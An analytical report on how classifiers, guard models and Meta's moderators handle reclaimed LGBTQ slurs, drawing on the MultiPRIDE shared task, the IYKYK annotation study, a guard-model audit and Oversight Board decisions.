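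The effect of the opposite error, wrongly labelling a post as reclaimed, is harder to judge. MultiPRIDE's "not reclaimed" label covers neutral statements and arguments about LGBTQ people as well as abuse, so the mislabelled post may be harmless. MultiPRIDE therefore doesn't measure how much abuse a filter would let through.

### Why Italian was easier

Italian had the most reclaimed examples and the highest agreement between annotators. Many of its posts were also easy to sort by vocabulary. In the organisers' count for the test set, "trans" appears in 451 posts that aren't reclaimed and only 5 that are. The words "forcio", "forci" and "forcia", which swap two letters of a common slur, appear 61 times, always in reclaimed posts. A system could do well by learning these words without learning to recognise reclamation.

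In *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026) of Bocconi University trained a simple linear classifier on counts of the words and short strings of letters in each post, giving rarer ones more weight. This decades-old technique came second in Italian with a macro F1 of 0.896, 0.002 behind the winner. When the team added similar posts from another Italian hate-speech dataset as context, the classifier found 70% of reclaimed posts, down from 81%. The added posts contained many slurs used with hostility, which apparently made the classifier more likely to treat slurs in general as hostile.

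The team also tried two versions of Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without training them for the task. The smaller one labelled 216 of the 218 posts in a validation set as reclaimed. Both models were small, so these results are weak evidence of how larger ones would perform.

The way the organisers selected posts probably helped the word-counting approach. They searched for slurs and identity terms, then kept posts that also contained words such as "pride", "rainbow", "rights" or "phobia", to find more reclaimed uses. This favours open, political uses of slurs, which are closer to Jeshion's pride reclamation. Friends who tease each other with the f-word seldom use those other words, so insular reclamation is likely to be rarer in the data than in life. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that systems may be relying on such surface cues.

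### What the systems got wrong

*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) used the same procedure for all three languages, but its F1 on reclaimed posts was 0.81 in Italian, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English. This suggests that the best teams' weaker results in English were not simply due to less work on that language. In Spanish, the system found 88% of the reclaimed posts, but nearly two thirds of the posts it labelled as reclaimed were not.

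*AVAHI at MultiPRIDE* (Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning English system. The team compiled a database of reclaimed terms with notes on how people use them, retrieved labelled posts similar to the one in question, and gave both to Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which made the decision. Dorn and colleagues also gave models worked examples, but this system picks new ones for each post. It ranked third from last in Italian, below the organisers' baseline. Its average confidence was between 0.86 and 0.89 in every setting, although its English decisions were much less reliable than its Italian ones, so a platform could hardly use that figure to decide which posts to send to a human.

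*KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 of its system's mistakes. In English, the system tended to label slurs as reclaimed when they weren't. These mistakes included sarcastic posts, such as one asking whether the writer can now start calling someone the f-word, and debates over whether the word can ever be affirming. In Italian, the system mostly missed reclaimed uses, particularly when people casually used slurs for themselves or their friends without explicitly expressing pride. On a platform, the English mistakes could leave abuse up, and the Italian mistakes could get harmless posts removed.

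HB and colleagues also found that the best threshold varied by language, from 0.58 in English to 0.50 in Spanish and 0.42 in Italian. A higher threshold means the system needs more evidence before it calls a post reclaimed. They report that setting a separate threshold for each language raised F1 by 2 to 5 percentage points. Even so, the system's two official English runs came last, with macro F1 scores of 0.45 and 0.40. The weaker run found 64% of the reclaimed posts but also labelled more than half of the other posts as reclaimed.

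### What author profiles added

Since reclamation depends so much on the speaker, the organisers expected author profiles to help. For the Italian and Spanish posts, teams could submit a second set of results from systems that also used the author's biography. Including the organisers' baselines, 24 runs have scores both with and without biographies. Nine scored higher with biographies, by at most 0.034, and 15 scored lower, some by more than 0.1.

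The best Italian result with biographies, 0.902, came from Mercurio, Talluto and colleagues (2026), in *LlaNa at MultiPRIDE*. Their system scored 0.884 without biographies. Much of its strength seems to have come from extra training examples, which the team made by translating posts containing reclaimed slurs from the English and Spanish data into Italian. In Spanish, the best system with biographies did worse than the best one without.

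Teams whose scores dropped blamed the content of the biographies. Many biographies contain only "Music lover" or "Madrid", which gives a classifier more words to process but no information about whether the author is queer. In the Spanish data, one person used a reclaimed slur for "queer" in a tweet about waking up even queerer than usual, but their biography gave a profession and a city.

Tedeschini and Fasulo used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge whether each tweet and its author's biography together suggested that the author belonged to or supported the LGBTQ+ community. It classified about 40% of the pairs this way. They trained one model on these judgments and combined it with a second model trained to recognise reclamation. In their own tests, the combination averaged 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, against 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary classifier given the same text.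 The differences weren't statistically significant, so the extra model may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Such profiling also reduces privacy, as the researchers acknowledge.

The author's identity still matters. In QueerReclaimLex, the prompt states that identity as a fact, and the annotators' verdict often changes with it. A biography is a weak clue to identity, and people who call themselves a slur in a tweet have already given a stronger one. Biographies might help more with posts that contain no hint of who wrote them, but MultiPRIDE doesn't report results for those separately.

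### Did models improve between 2024 and 2026?

LLaMA 2's 0.53 and the best Italian systems' 0.90 measure different things, so the higher figure does not show that the problem is nearly solved. LLaMA 2's score is an F1 for finding harmful texts among in-group tweets that a classifier had already misclassified. The Italian score averages two F1 scores, one for reclaimed uses and one for all other uses, most of which were easy to classify. The best Italian system's F1 on reclaimed posts alone was 0.83.

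The stronger evidence of progress comes from training on labelled examples. Crescenzi and colleagues report that a 2024 study, which prompted language models to spot reclaimed slurs in Italian without training them on examples, achieved a macro F1 of 0.58 at best. Two years later, a word-counting program trained on about a thousand labelled tweets reached 0.90. The two studies used different posts, which may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that a modest number of local examples helps considerably, at least where posts that reclaim a slur use different words from hostile ones.

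English is the only language the two projects share, and it shows little evidence of progress. The best system's F1 on reclaimed posts was 0.35, even with a much newer language model than those Dorn and colleagues had tested. The low score may be due as much to the labels as to the systems. With an alpha of 0.16, the English annotators agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, and a system that understood every post would still have lost points whenever a narrow majority of five annotators misread one.

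## Guard models and a community that disagrees

The organisers of MultiPRIDE settled disagreements between annotators by majority vote. Chance and colleagues wanted to study the disagreements, so their IYKYK ("if you know, you know") dataset keeps every annotator's answers. It contains 300 English posts, 100 each with the f-word, the b-word and the n-word. Every annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur in the posts they labelled. In November 2026, Chance and Chang used the same posts to test guard models and other systems that might replace Perspective.

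### How much the annotators disagreed

Most of the f-word posts came from Twitter, and the rest from existing datasets of hateful or toxic text. The researchers recruited annotators through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work in AI research. Six people labelled the f-word posts. (One sentence in the paper says nine, but its tables fit six.)

For each post, the annotators first assumed the author was in-group and labeled the use as pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. They also judged whether the use was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and what the context was, such as quotation or sarcasm. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the author was in-group, and whether they would if the author was out-group.

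The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two annotators give the same post different labels, and Dₑ is how often they would do so if the same labels were assigned at random. The scale is the same as for Cohen's kappa, and researchers generally regard 0.80 as high. For the f-word, the average over all seven questions was 0.15.

| Question about the f-word posts | Share of answers | Alpha |
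|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed, whether as pride or insular | 49% | 0.10 |
| Derogatory | 57% | 0.27 |
| Report it if the author is in-group | 29% | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is out-group | 56% | 0.24 |

An alpha of 0.10 on the first question means that two annotators disagreed roughly 45% of the time about whether a use was reclaimed, compared with 50% by chance. The annotators never unanimously classed a post as pride reclamation or as insular for any of the three slurs. The first two shares add up to more than 100%, so annotators must have considered some uses both reclaimed and derogatory. The instructions allowed this because friends can insult each other with a word they have reclaimed.

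Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community isn't enough to make someone's labels a reliable standard. That seems right for these posts. But they had no out-group annotators for comparison, so members may still agree with each other more than outsiders would. They also chose not to train the annotators, so some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the instructions. Six people with ties to AI research can't represent LGBTQ people in general, and the researchers don't claim they do.

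### Why members differ

The researchers interviewed seven annotators, three of whom had labelled the f-word posts. All three had grown up with similar slurs in other languages. One found the English word more "chic" than the slurs in their native language, which they associated with class and caste. This annotator thought harm depended on the speaker's intent, and that "any word really" could cause it.

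Another interviewee, who is trans, did not reclaim the f-word. They saw it as a word that cisgender gay men had reclaimed, which made it out-group language for them, even though people also use it to abuse trans people. Two of the three said it works as a catch-all insult because many people don't distinguish between being gay and being trans.

One of them also described the dilemma this creates for a moderator. Removing a post that one person finds harmful may spare that person but hurt others who use the word for their own reasons. The interviewee had little trust in the existing systems but did not know what a better one would look like. They said Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans".

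Some disagreements arose simply because annotators could not see who had written a post or what it was replying to. In a few posts, the f-word was British or Australian slang for a cigarette.

### What made annotators want to report a post

Chance and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict whether an annotator would want to report a post, using the answers for all three slurs. They then counted how often the model used each feature. It used the author's assumed identity most, and it also often used whether the annotator found the use derogatory and whether the author aimed the slur at themselves. The author's identity ranked high partly because the researchers entered each post twice and changed only the author. The count also doesn't show whether a feature made reporting more or less likely.

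A second analysis asked when an annotator's answer changed with the author. For the f-word, it was 42 percentage points more likely to change if the annotator read the use as pride reclamation rather than as neither kind, and 19 points more likely if they read it as insular. It was 15 points less likely to change for posts that discussed the slur than for posts that discussed identity. This makes sense, since a remark about the history of a word can be acceptable from anyone. (The paper's text says that these results are not statistically significant, while its table marks many of them as significant. With six annotators, they are suggestive at best.)

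### Perspective and the imagined outsider

The researchers then compared Perspective's identity-attack score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. Across all three slurs, the average gap was 0.30 when annotators assumed the author was in-group and 0.22 when they assumed the author was an outsider. The scores from Perspective, which receives no information about the author, were therefore closer to the annotators' judgments of posts by outsiders.

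Most of this difference comes from the n-word, where the gaps were 0.42 and 0.14. For the f-word they were 0.31 and 0.30, so Perspective matched both sets of judgments about equally badly. A related comparison using majority votes instead of shares gave 0.69 for in-group authors and 0.30 for outsiders. So whether Perspective scores uses of the f-word as if outsiders wrote them depends on how one combines the annotators' answers.

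Perspective gave a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the slang word for cigarettes, a score of at least 0.70 as an attack on identity. It gave only about 0.10 to a post that told someone to shut up and called them the f-word, although every annotator who judged that post would have reported it if an outsider had written it. At any threshold between those scores, Perspective would have blocked the post about smoking and allowed the insult.

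### Turning different outputs into one label

In their audit, Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and paired each with a general-purpose model from the same family. They counted a use as reclaimed if most annotators had chosen either kind of reclamation, and as derogatory otherwise. Not all of the systems classify uses as reclaimed or derogatory, so the researchers had to convert their outputs to those labels.

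| System | Where its policy is | What it returns | Counted as "derogatory" if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | List of hazards in the prompt | "Safe" or "unsafe", and the hazards it found | "Unsafe" |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Learned in training | Yes or no to three questions about a chat | It calls the post a harmful request |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | One written rule in the prompt | Probability that the text breaks the rule | Above 0.5 |
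| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Fixed categories | Flags and scores | A written label says so |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, WildLlama | The researchers' prompt | A written label and explanation | The label says so |
| Perspective | Fixed definition | Identity-attack score | Above 0.7 |

Putting a moderation policy in the prompt is a fairly new idea. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), who built the original *Llama Guard* at Meta, objected that services such as Perspective enforce a fixed policy. They trained a language model to read a list of forbidden categories along with the conversation. They sometimes deleted the category that a text violated from the list and relabeled the text "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories it was given.

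ShieldGemma takes this further by judging one rule at a time. The prompt asks whether the text violates the rule, and the model's next word should be "Yes" or "No". Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the calculation in *ShieldGemma*. With their standard settings, it amounts to:

score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

Its hate-speech policy lists racial slurs as an example of forbidden content but allows positive references to a protected group. The policy doesn't mention reclaimed slurs, so the model has to infer which part applies.

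The labels that Chance and Chang attribute to Omni-Moderation in the table probably came from a GPT model. OpenAI's developer guide describes Omni-Moderation as a classifier that returns only flags and scores, so it can't write labels. But developers can request those scores in the same call as a reply from a text-generating model, and Chance and Chang mention an "integrated configuration". This would also explain why the Omni-Moderation results resemble GPT-4o's so closely.

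Posts that annotators considered reclaimed often received hate and harassment scores higher than the share of annotators who had called them derogatory. Many derogatory posts, especially those containing the b-word, scored close to zero for hate.

### Results for the f-word and for all three slurs

Across all 300 posts, Cohen's kappa between each system and the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30, somewhat better than chance. Two thirds of these posts contain the b-word or the n-word, so the pooled figures provide little evidence about LGBTQ users.

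Agreement on the f-word was also low, positive for some model families and negative for others. The systems generally did better on the b-word and worse on the n-word. Llama Guard 3 flagged a high share of the reclaimed f-word posts, nearly always as hate and in fewer than ten cases as sexual content. It flagged reclaimed and derogatory posts under largely the same categories.

WildGuard classed every reclaimed post as a harmful request, for all three slurs. It was correct on only 37% of the posts, while a system that flagged everything would have been correct on 41%, the share labeled derogatory. WildGuard must therefore have let through about a dozen posts that the majority had not called reclaimed. Some of these may have been harmless, like the one about cigarettes, but by the labels they were derogatory posts that it should have caught.

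Whether a flag was an error also depends on the rule. Inan and colleagues' original policy covered statements that "contain slurs", so a system that followed it could flag a reclaimed slur without overblocking. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines Llama Guard 3's hate category more narrowly, as content that is hateful towards people because of a protected characteristic or that perpetuates negative stereotypes. A gay man's joke about himself and his friends would usually fit neither description, so flagging it would be overblocking under Meta's rule.

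### A post is not a request

WildGuard's result looks worse than it is. Its developers built it to screen conversations with chatbots, where it judges whether a user's request is harmful. The audit gave it social media posts that contained no request, so that question had no good answer.

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma were also made for chatbots. Llama Guard 3's rules begin "AI models should not create content that", which fits a person's tweet poorly. Inan and colleagues had argued that tools for moderating websites make poor chatbot filters, and chatbot filters are probably poor tools for moderating websites too.

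Chance and Chang accept that their results don't show that these systems fail at their intended jobs. They tested the systems on posts because platforms increasingly reuse them for moderation. This is a reasonable defence of the test, and the results are a good argument against using WildGuard to moderate a queer forum. They are weaker evidence for the audit's general conclusion that it matters little whether a system was built for moderation. One of the four pairs probably compared two text-generating models from OpenAI, and in another, WildGuard's output answered a different question. In the remaining two pairs, Llama Guard 3's F1 was 0.01 higher than the general-purpose Llama's, and ShieldGemma also did better than Gemma 2.

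### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang gave the general-purpose models a long prompt with definitions and an instruction to assume an in-group author. They also tried a short prompt that asked for a label without defining either option. The annotators had always assumed an in-group author when choosing between the kinds of reclamation, so only the long prompt matched their task. Any improvement with the long prompt could come from the definitions, the information about the author, or both.

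Most of Gemma 2's label changes under the long prompt were corrections for all three slurs, including the f-word. When Llama 3.1 and WildLlama changed a label, they usually made it worse. GPT-4o changed fewer of its f-word labels than any other model.

The researchers also asked the models to choose the context of each use from eight options, which the long prompt also defined. With that prompt, Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 25% to 41%, while WildLlama's fell from 28% to 5%, which is worse than guessing. WildLlama began giving the same three answers regardless of the post's content.

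The models tended to mention LGBTQ identity and relationships when explaining why they called an f-word post reclaimed under the short prompt, but under the long prompt their explanations mostly used the wording of the definitions instead. *LPG* (2026), a paper on faster guard models, suggests a possible reason. It reports that models left to reason freely tend to process the policy only superficially and default to patterns learned in safety training.

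### How ShieldGemma improved without reading better

The researchers added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score, with reclaimed posts as the target, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. One sentence seems to have fixed much of the problem, which looks like a success for policies written into prompts.

But the sentence also lowered the scores of derogatory posts. ShieldGemma's estimated probability that a post broke the rule fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. A drop of 0.13 changes the verdict only on posts that had scored between 0.50 and 0.63. An operator could have allowed the same posts without changing the policy by raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.63.

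This kind of leniency raises F1 because most of the posts are reclaimed. A program that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's improved score, but would let through all the abuse. Since ShieldGemma initially flagged too much, almost any change that made it more lenient would have raised its F1. Gemma 2's improvement may have the same cause, because with one of the two prompts, presumably the short one, it almost never answered "reclaimed".

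Chance and Chang call the drop uniform and conclude that the new sentence did not help ShieldGemma tell the two uses apart. This is a little too strong, because the drop was twice as large for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word, the drop was slightly larger for derogatory posts. The new sentence therefore probably worked best on the f-word. Comparing AUC before and after would show whether ShieldGemma got better at ranking the posts, but the audit relies on F1, accuracy and kappa, which all depend on the threshold.

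Zeng and colleagues warned in 2024 that ShieldGemma might interpret violations too conservatively, and advised users to adjust the threshold. Adjusting it takes less work than rewriting the policy, but on a platform either change would also let through some posts that use the f-word as an insult.

### Which systems can be corrected?

According to Chance and Chang, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard can't be corrected through the prompt and also have the criteria that are hardest to see. From this they argue that a transparent policy makes a system correctable.

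Llama Guard 3 doesn't fit this argument. Meta publishes the full text of the model's categories in its documentation and invites developers to rewrite them for their own purposes. Chance and Chang describe the model's policy elsewhere in the paper as public and easy to check. They could have added a sentence about reclaimed slurs to its hate category, as they did for ShieldGemma, but they ran Llama Guard 3 only once, without that change. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the change would have helped.

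The argument holds better for WildGuard, which doesn't accept a written policy, and for Omni-Moderation's scores, whose categories only OpenAI can change. A platform that uses Omni-Moderation can choose its own thresholds, though OpenAI warns that they may need adjusting whenever it upgrades the model.

### What a majority label leaves out

The audit counts a system as wrong when it disagrees with most of the annotators, but IYKYK was meant to show that the annotators often have no common view. Six people labeled each f-word post, so the vote can be tied. The audit also expects a good moderator to call a post derogatory if the annotators chose "neither", even though "neither" doesn't mean derogatory. An annotator who saw that a post was about cigarettes, for example, would presumably have chosen "neither".

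Noise in the labels may also explain some of the differences between slurs, because any system would score badly against labels on which people agree no more than chance would predict. The annotators' alpha for whether a use was reclaimed was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, and the systems' results followed the same order. Chance and Chang mention annotation as a possible cause, but they also suggest that the systems may be least able to recognise the language of Black users, which may also be right.

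The same dataset contained a better test, because its annotators had also said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post. They agreed more on this than on what counts as reclaimed. Their answers also differ from the audit's labels. About half of the judgments on f-word posts were "neither", but only 29% supported reporting the post if its author was in-group. A system could therefore disagree with many of the audit's labels and still do what the annotators wanted.

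The models showed little sign of this uncertainty. When the researchers asked them the same question three times, their explanations were nearly identical each time, and three of the models repeated theirs word for word.

### Newer guard models

Several of the systems, including Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, date from 2024, which is old by the standards of late 2026. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, lists newer ones, including Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1. The general-purpose models are also small or outdated. Omni-Moderation also dates from 2024, but OpenAI still recommends it alongside its newest models. In *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company acknowledges that the system may be biased towards certain demographic terms, despite extra training meant to reduce this.

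Some newer guard models can apply whatever policy an operator supplies. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes one with four billion parameters that achieved an F1 of 0.88 on a test with changing policies, about the same as a much larger general-purpose model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 with its built-in policy replaced by that of the social network Bluesky. It also tested Shieldstral, a small guard model trained to work with different policies, by giving it the whole Bluesky policy and asking about ten kinds of harm one at a time.

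Chance and Chang tested none of these, and a model that follows written rules more closely might well handle an exception for reclaimed slurs better than ShieldGemma did. But someone would still have to write the exception. If it covered in-group authors who use the f-word, it would have to specify whether a trans woman is in-group. The trans annotator who thinks the word belongs to gay men might disagree on that with a trans woman who has been called it in the street.

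## Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs

Meta's rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads ban slurs, but an exception written years ago lets people reclaim them. The company keeps removing posts that the exception covers. Most of the public evidence of these removals comes from the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta set up in 2020 to review its moderation. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its wider recommendations.

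### The written rule

Meta's Hateful Conduct policy forbids describing people with slurs or using slurs to attack them. It defines slurs as words that inherently create "an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" for people with a protected characteristic, such as their sexual orientation. Users may still repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, or use it "self-referentially or in an empowering way", as long as their intent is clear. Meta restated that condition in January 2025, but the policy quoted in the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) already required people to indicate their intent clearly and warned that Meta might remove the post if they didn't.

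Meta keeps a separate list of banned slurs for each "market", a combination of countries and languages or dialects, and its staff audit the lists once a year. In 2022, after the Board took up a case about Arabic slurs for effeminate men, Meta audited the word "zamel", dropped it from the Arabic list and kept it on the list for the Maghreb. Meta said it bans slurs globally but chooses the words locally. The Board couldn't tell from this whether a word on one market's list is banned everywhere, and users would be even less likely to know.

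### A poem in eight images

In January 2025, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, criticised "radical feminism" and the "LGBT agenda" in a speech at the World Economic Forum. A few days later, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel, a post of several images that readers swipe through. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes what happened next.

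The poem spans eight images of text and attacks the government and people who would not protest against it. In the second image, the poet speculates that the reader feels unaffected because they are not a "puto, trava, woman, retiree or a student". "Puto" is a slur for gay men and "trava" is a slur for trans women, though LGBTQ people in Argentina also use these words for themselves. The poet uses "puto" again in the fourth image, in a passage about people who say they have gay friends but won't march for them.

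A day after the poem went up, Meta's software flagged the second image, but not the fourth, for review by a human moderator. The moderator, who could see only the flagged image, decided that it broke the Hateful Conduct policy. Meta removed it, left the other seven in place and put a strike on the user's account. The user appealed the same day, and a second reviewer upheld the decision. Nobody had reported the post, which had about 1,000 likes.

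The user then appealed to the Board. Once the Board selected the case, Meta's policy experts read all eight images, restored the missing one and withdrew the strike.

The seven hidden images only partly explain the wrong decision. The experts also had more freedom to interpret the poem than the moderators did, and they drew on their knowledge of Argentine politics. The Board treats the hidden images and the limits on moderators' interpretation as separate faults, either of which would have led to the wrong decision. A moderator following Meta's guidance might have removed the poem even after seeing all of it, because internal guidelines define condemnation as "denouncing or challenging the use of the slur or hateful conduct", and the poem never does that directly.

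Meta eventually decided that the poem condemned the government by borrowing anti-LGBTQ rhetoric. The Board accepted this reading as possible, but thought the poem also condemned indifference, including that of self-described allies who are comfortable using the slurs but won't protest. It thought the post touched on several exceptions without fitting neatly into any. If Meta's experts and the Board can read the same eight images and give different reasons for allowing them, a moderator who has to match a post to one exception will often fail.

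In 2022, Meta told the Board that it could only take down an Instagram carousel as a whole, and the Board objected that this was disproportionate. By 2025, Meta could remove a single image. This was supposed to be a milder penalty, but it left the poem online with part of it missing, and readers would not necessarily have known. The Board also asked when moderators can see a full carousel. Meta answered but refused to let the Board publish the answer.

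### Should moderators guess at intent?

Meta lets moderators consider intent only when it is clear from the content itself. Meta gave the example of a post that states "I denounce the use of" the slur in question. It told the Board that "divining intent" in hate speech "invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement".

This argument is serious because even the community members in Chance and colleagues' study agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance about which posts to report. Moderators who guess will also disagree, and their guesses may depend on whether a user's photo or dialect matches their idea of a gay person. If only explicit statements count, all users at least have to meet the same requirement.

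The Board replied that people seldom state their intent in a set phrase, and that it should be enough for the post as a whole to make their intent clear. The poem did so through artistic language and references to current politics. The Board argued that if Meta employs human reviewers, it should rely on their ability to interpret what they read. Meta says it already assigns reviewers to markets for their knowledge of the language and culture.

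The Board has the better case on the written exception. A gay man who teases a friend with the f-word does not first announce that he is reclaiming it, so a moderator who waits for an announcement will in practice apply the exception only to activists and educators. Meanwhile, an abuser can easily type "I denounce" in front of a slur. But the Board offers no evidence that moderators with more discretion would make fewer mistakes, and it leaves Meta's worry about inconsistency largely unanswered.

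### Posts that did state their intent

Three years before the poem, Meta's moderators had removed a post that met even the literal standard. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arabic culture posted ten pictures of words that people use against effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, said the user did not "condone or encourage the use of these words" and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

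Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post in turn. The first, responding to a report of nudity, left it up. The second, responding to a report of sexual solicitation, removed it as hate speech. The third restored it on appeal. Another user then reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it, and a fifth upheld the removal. Meta restored it only because an employee happened to notice the removal and requested a higher level of review through an internal form. As the Board pointed out, relying on staff to notice favours posts in English and accounts that Meta's staff are likely to follow.

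It isn't known why three of the five moderators got it wrong, because Meta doesn't ask moderators to record their reasons. One possible cause is that their detailed guidance existed only in English. The 3–2 split supports Meta's point about inconsistency, but the moderators were applying a rule meant to prevent inconsistency.

Extra review hasn't prevented such errors either. The Oversight Board's *Heritage of Pride* concerns a January 2022 post by a verified American account that teaches people about the LGBTQ movement. The post showed a man with a sign telling people to call him "Mr" followed by the f-word, and the caption quoted James Baldwin on love and praised "infinite queer beauty". The account was eligible for cross-check, which gives some users' posts additional review before Meta acts on them. Meta removed the post anyway, and restored it after the Board asked about it.

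Meta removed another American performer's video of a drag act because the caption described its author as a "martyr", preceded by an adjective formed from the f-slur. Meta concedes in *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) that the removal was an error.

### An image without a slur

The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, from April 2026, concerns a moderation mistake involving nine images that a Brazilian user posted in September 2025. The images were about older generations of lesbians, whom she called "grandmothers". Two contained "sapatão", a slur for lesbians that she and others have reclaimed. One line read "Toda sapatão é uma potência", which OutFront Magazine translates as "Every dyke is a force".

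Meta removed a different image, whose text explained that people used to describe women who had lived together for decades as having "very close friendships". Meta later acknowledged that this image contained no slur, and added that the rest of the carousel used the word in an explicitly positive way.

Neither the Board nor Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) explains how this happened. Perhaps a moderator or a program found the slur elsewhere in the carousel and attached the violation to the wrong image. If so, the error was almost the opposite of the one in Argentina, where the moderator saw too little of the post. It would also mean that showing moderators the full carousel, as the Board recommended after the Argentine case, does not guarantee a correct decision.

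### Five posts in June 2026

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts from between April and November 2025 that Meta restored after the Board raised them. Two are about LGBTQ people. In a clip from Greece promoting a drag queen's podcast, a transgender guest who is also a drag queen talks about having the walk and clothes of a "big" Greek equivalent of the f-slur. In a video from Berlin, a user speaking Turkish calls themselves the Turkish equivalent and jokes about shocking the city's Turks.

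Both speakers are clearly talking about themselves, so these are among the easiest cases for a moderator. The Berlin video may have been harder to route to the right reviewer because its language and location suggest different markets, but the Board does not discuss this.

The other three posts have nothing to do with sexuality or gender. They are a friendly greeting in Ecuador that uses a word for indigenous and mestizo people, an American rap battle between a Black and a white rapper, and a Hindi video about a Dalit revolutionary. They suggest that Meta's problem with this exception is a general one, but they shouldn't count as evidence about LGBTQ users.

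They also show that Meta applies a wider exception than its written one. The Ecuadorian user was greeting someone else, so "self-referentially" doesn't obviously fit. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) explains that the company also allows slurs used "in a positive context" or to highlight "historical realities". A moderator who had only the public wording could reasonably have removed the greeting.

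### What Meta began to allow in January 2025

Meta's update of January 7, 2025, which restated the condition about intent, also relaxed its rules on anti-LGBTQ speech. It allowed users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, which Meta justified as part of political and religious debate. Users could also argue on religious grounds for keeping gay people out of teaching, the police and the military. The Board later advised Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy's explanation of the change. After the Brazilian decision, a GLAAD spokesperson told The Advocate that the company still "has a long way to go to improve safety for LGBTQ users".

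Meta continued to ban slurs and to treat sexual orientation and gender identity as protected characteristics. Its rules allow a stranger to tell a gay man that he is mentally ill, and they also allow the gay man to call himself the f-word. The stranger's comment stays up, but Meta may remove the gay man's post.

The rule no longer forbids the stranger's comment, so a filter that leaves it up is not underblocking. Meta's error rates could therefore fall while LGBTQ users see more abuse.

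As Zuckerberg had announced that month, Meta also began to rely more on user reports and less on proactive detection, and it told the Board that this applied to hateful conduct. This should reduce overblocking of posts that bother nobody. The Argentine poem is a good example, since Meta's software found it without any user complaining. (The removal took place later in the same month as the announcement, so the change had evidently not reached it.)

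But user reports are also an unreliable way to find violations. The user who posted the Arabic words told the Board that homophobic trolls regularly mass-reported the account's content, and both removals of that post followed reports. Waiting for reports could leave accounts that trolls target more exposed to removals than others.

A report also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at the post. The Board's 2024 decision *Post in Polish Targeting Trans People* concerns a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Eleven users reported it. Meta's software closed most of the reports without human review, and the moderators who saw the post left it up. The Board ruled that the post broke the rules on both hate speech and suicide. More proactive detection might not have helped, because the joke contains no slur and a filter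 could easily misclassify it as a remark about curtains.

### Did the changes work?

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content stayed largely the same for most problem areas. Meta seems to have reduced overblocking without letting through much more violating content.

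By contrast, Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a report that counted abusive comments to lawmakers before and after the change. Hateful comments, including racist, sexist and homophobic slurs, rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying comments rose from 15,700 to 39,900. Over the same period, Meta halved the amount of harmful content that its algorithms removed automatically.

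That last figure could explain Meta's drop in mistakes, because a company that removes half as many posts and is no better at choosing them will also make half as many wrongful removals. Meta may have defined mistakes differently, and its figure covers only the United States, but the drop on its own doesn't show that the filters became more accurate.

The two accounts of abuse conflict less than they seem to. Prevalence is an estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules, so comments on a few hundred politicians' pages barely affect it. It also counts only what the current rules forbid, and Meta had just removed some of its prohibitions. The lawmakers' figures don't separate homophobic slurs from other abuse, and some of the increase may reflect more comments overall or an angrier year in politics. Neither source shows how much more anti-LGBTQ abuse ordinary users now see.

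### From human moderators to AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that AI systems would take over much of its enforcement in the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta expects them to adapt to slang, code words and "niche subcultures", which would help with reclaimed slurs. But its early results cover only scams, fake celebrity accounts, stolen passwords and sexual solicitation, not slurs.

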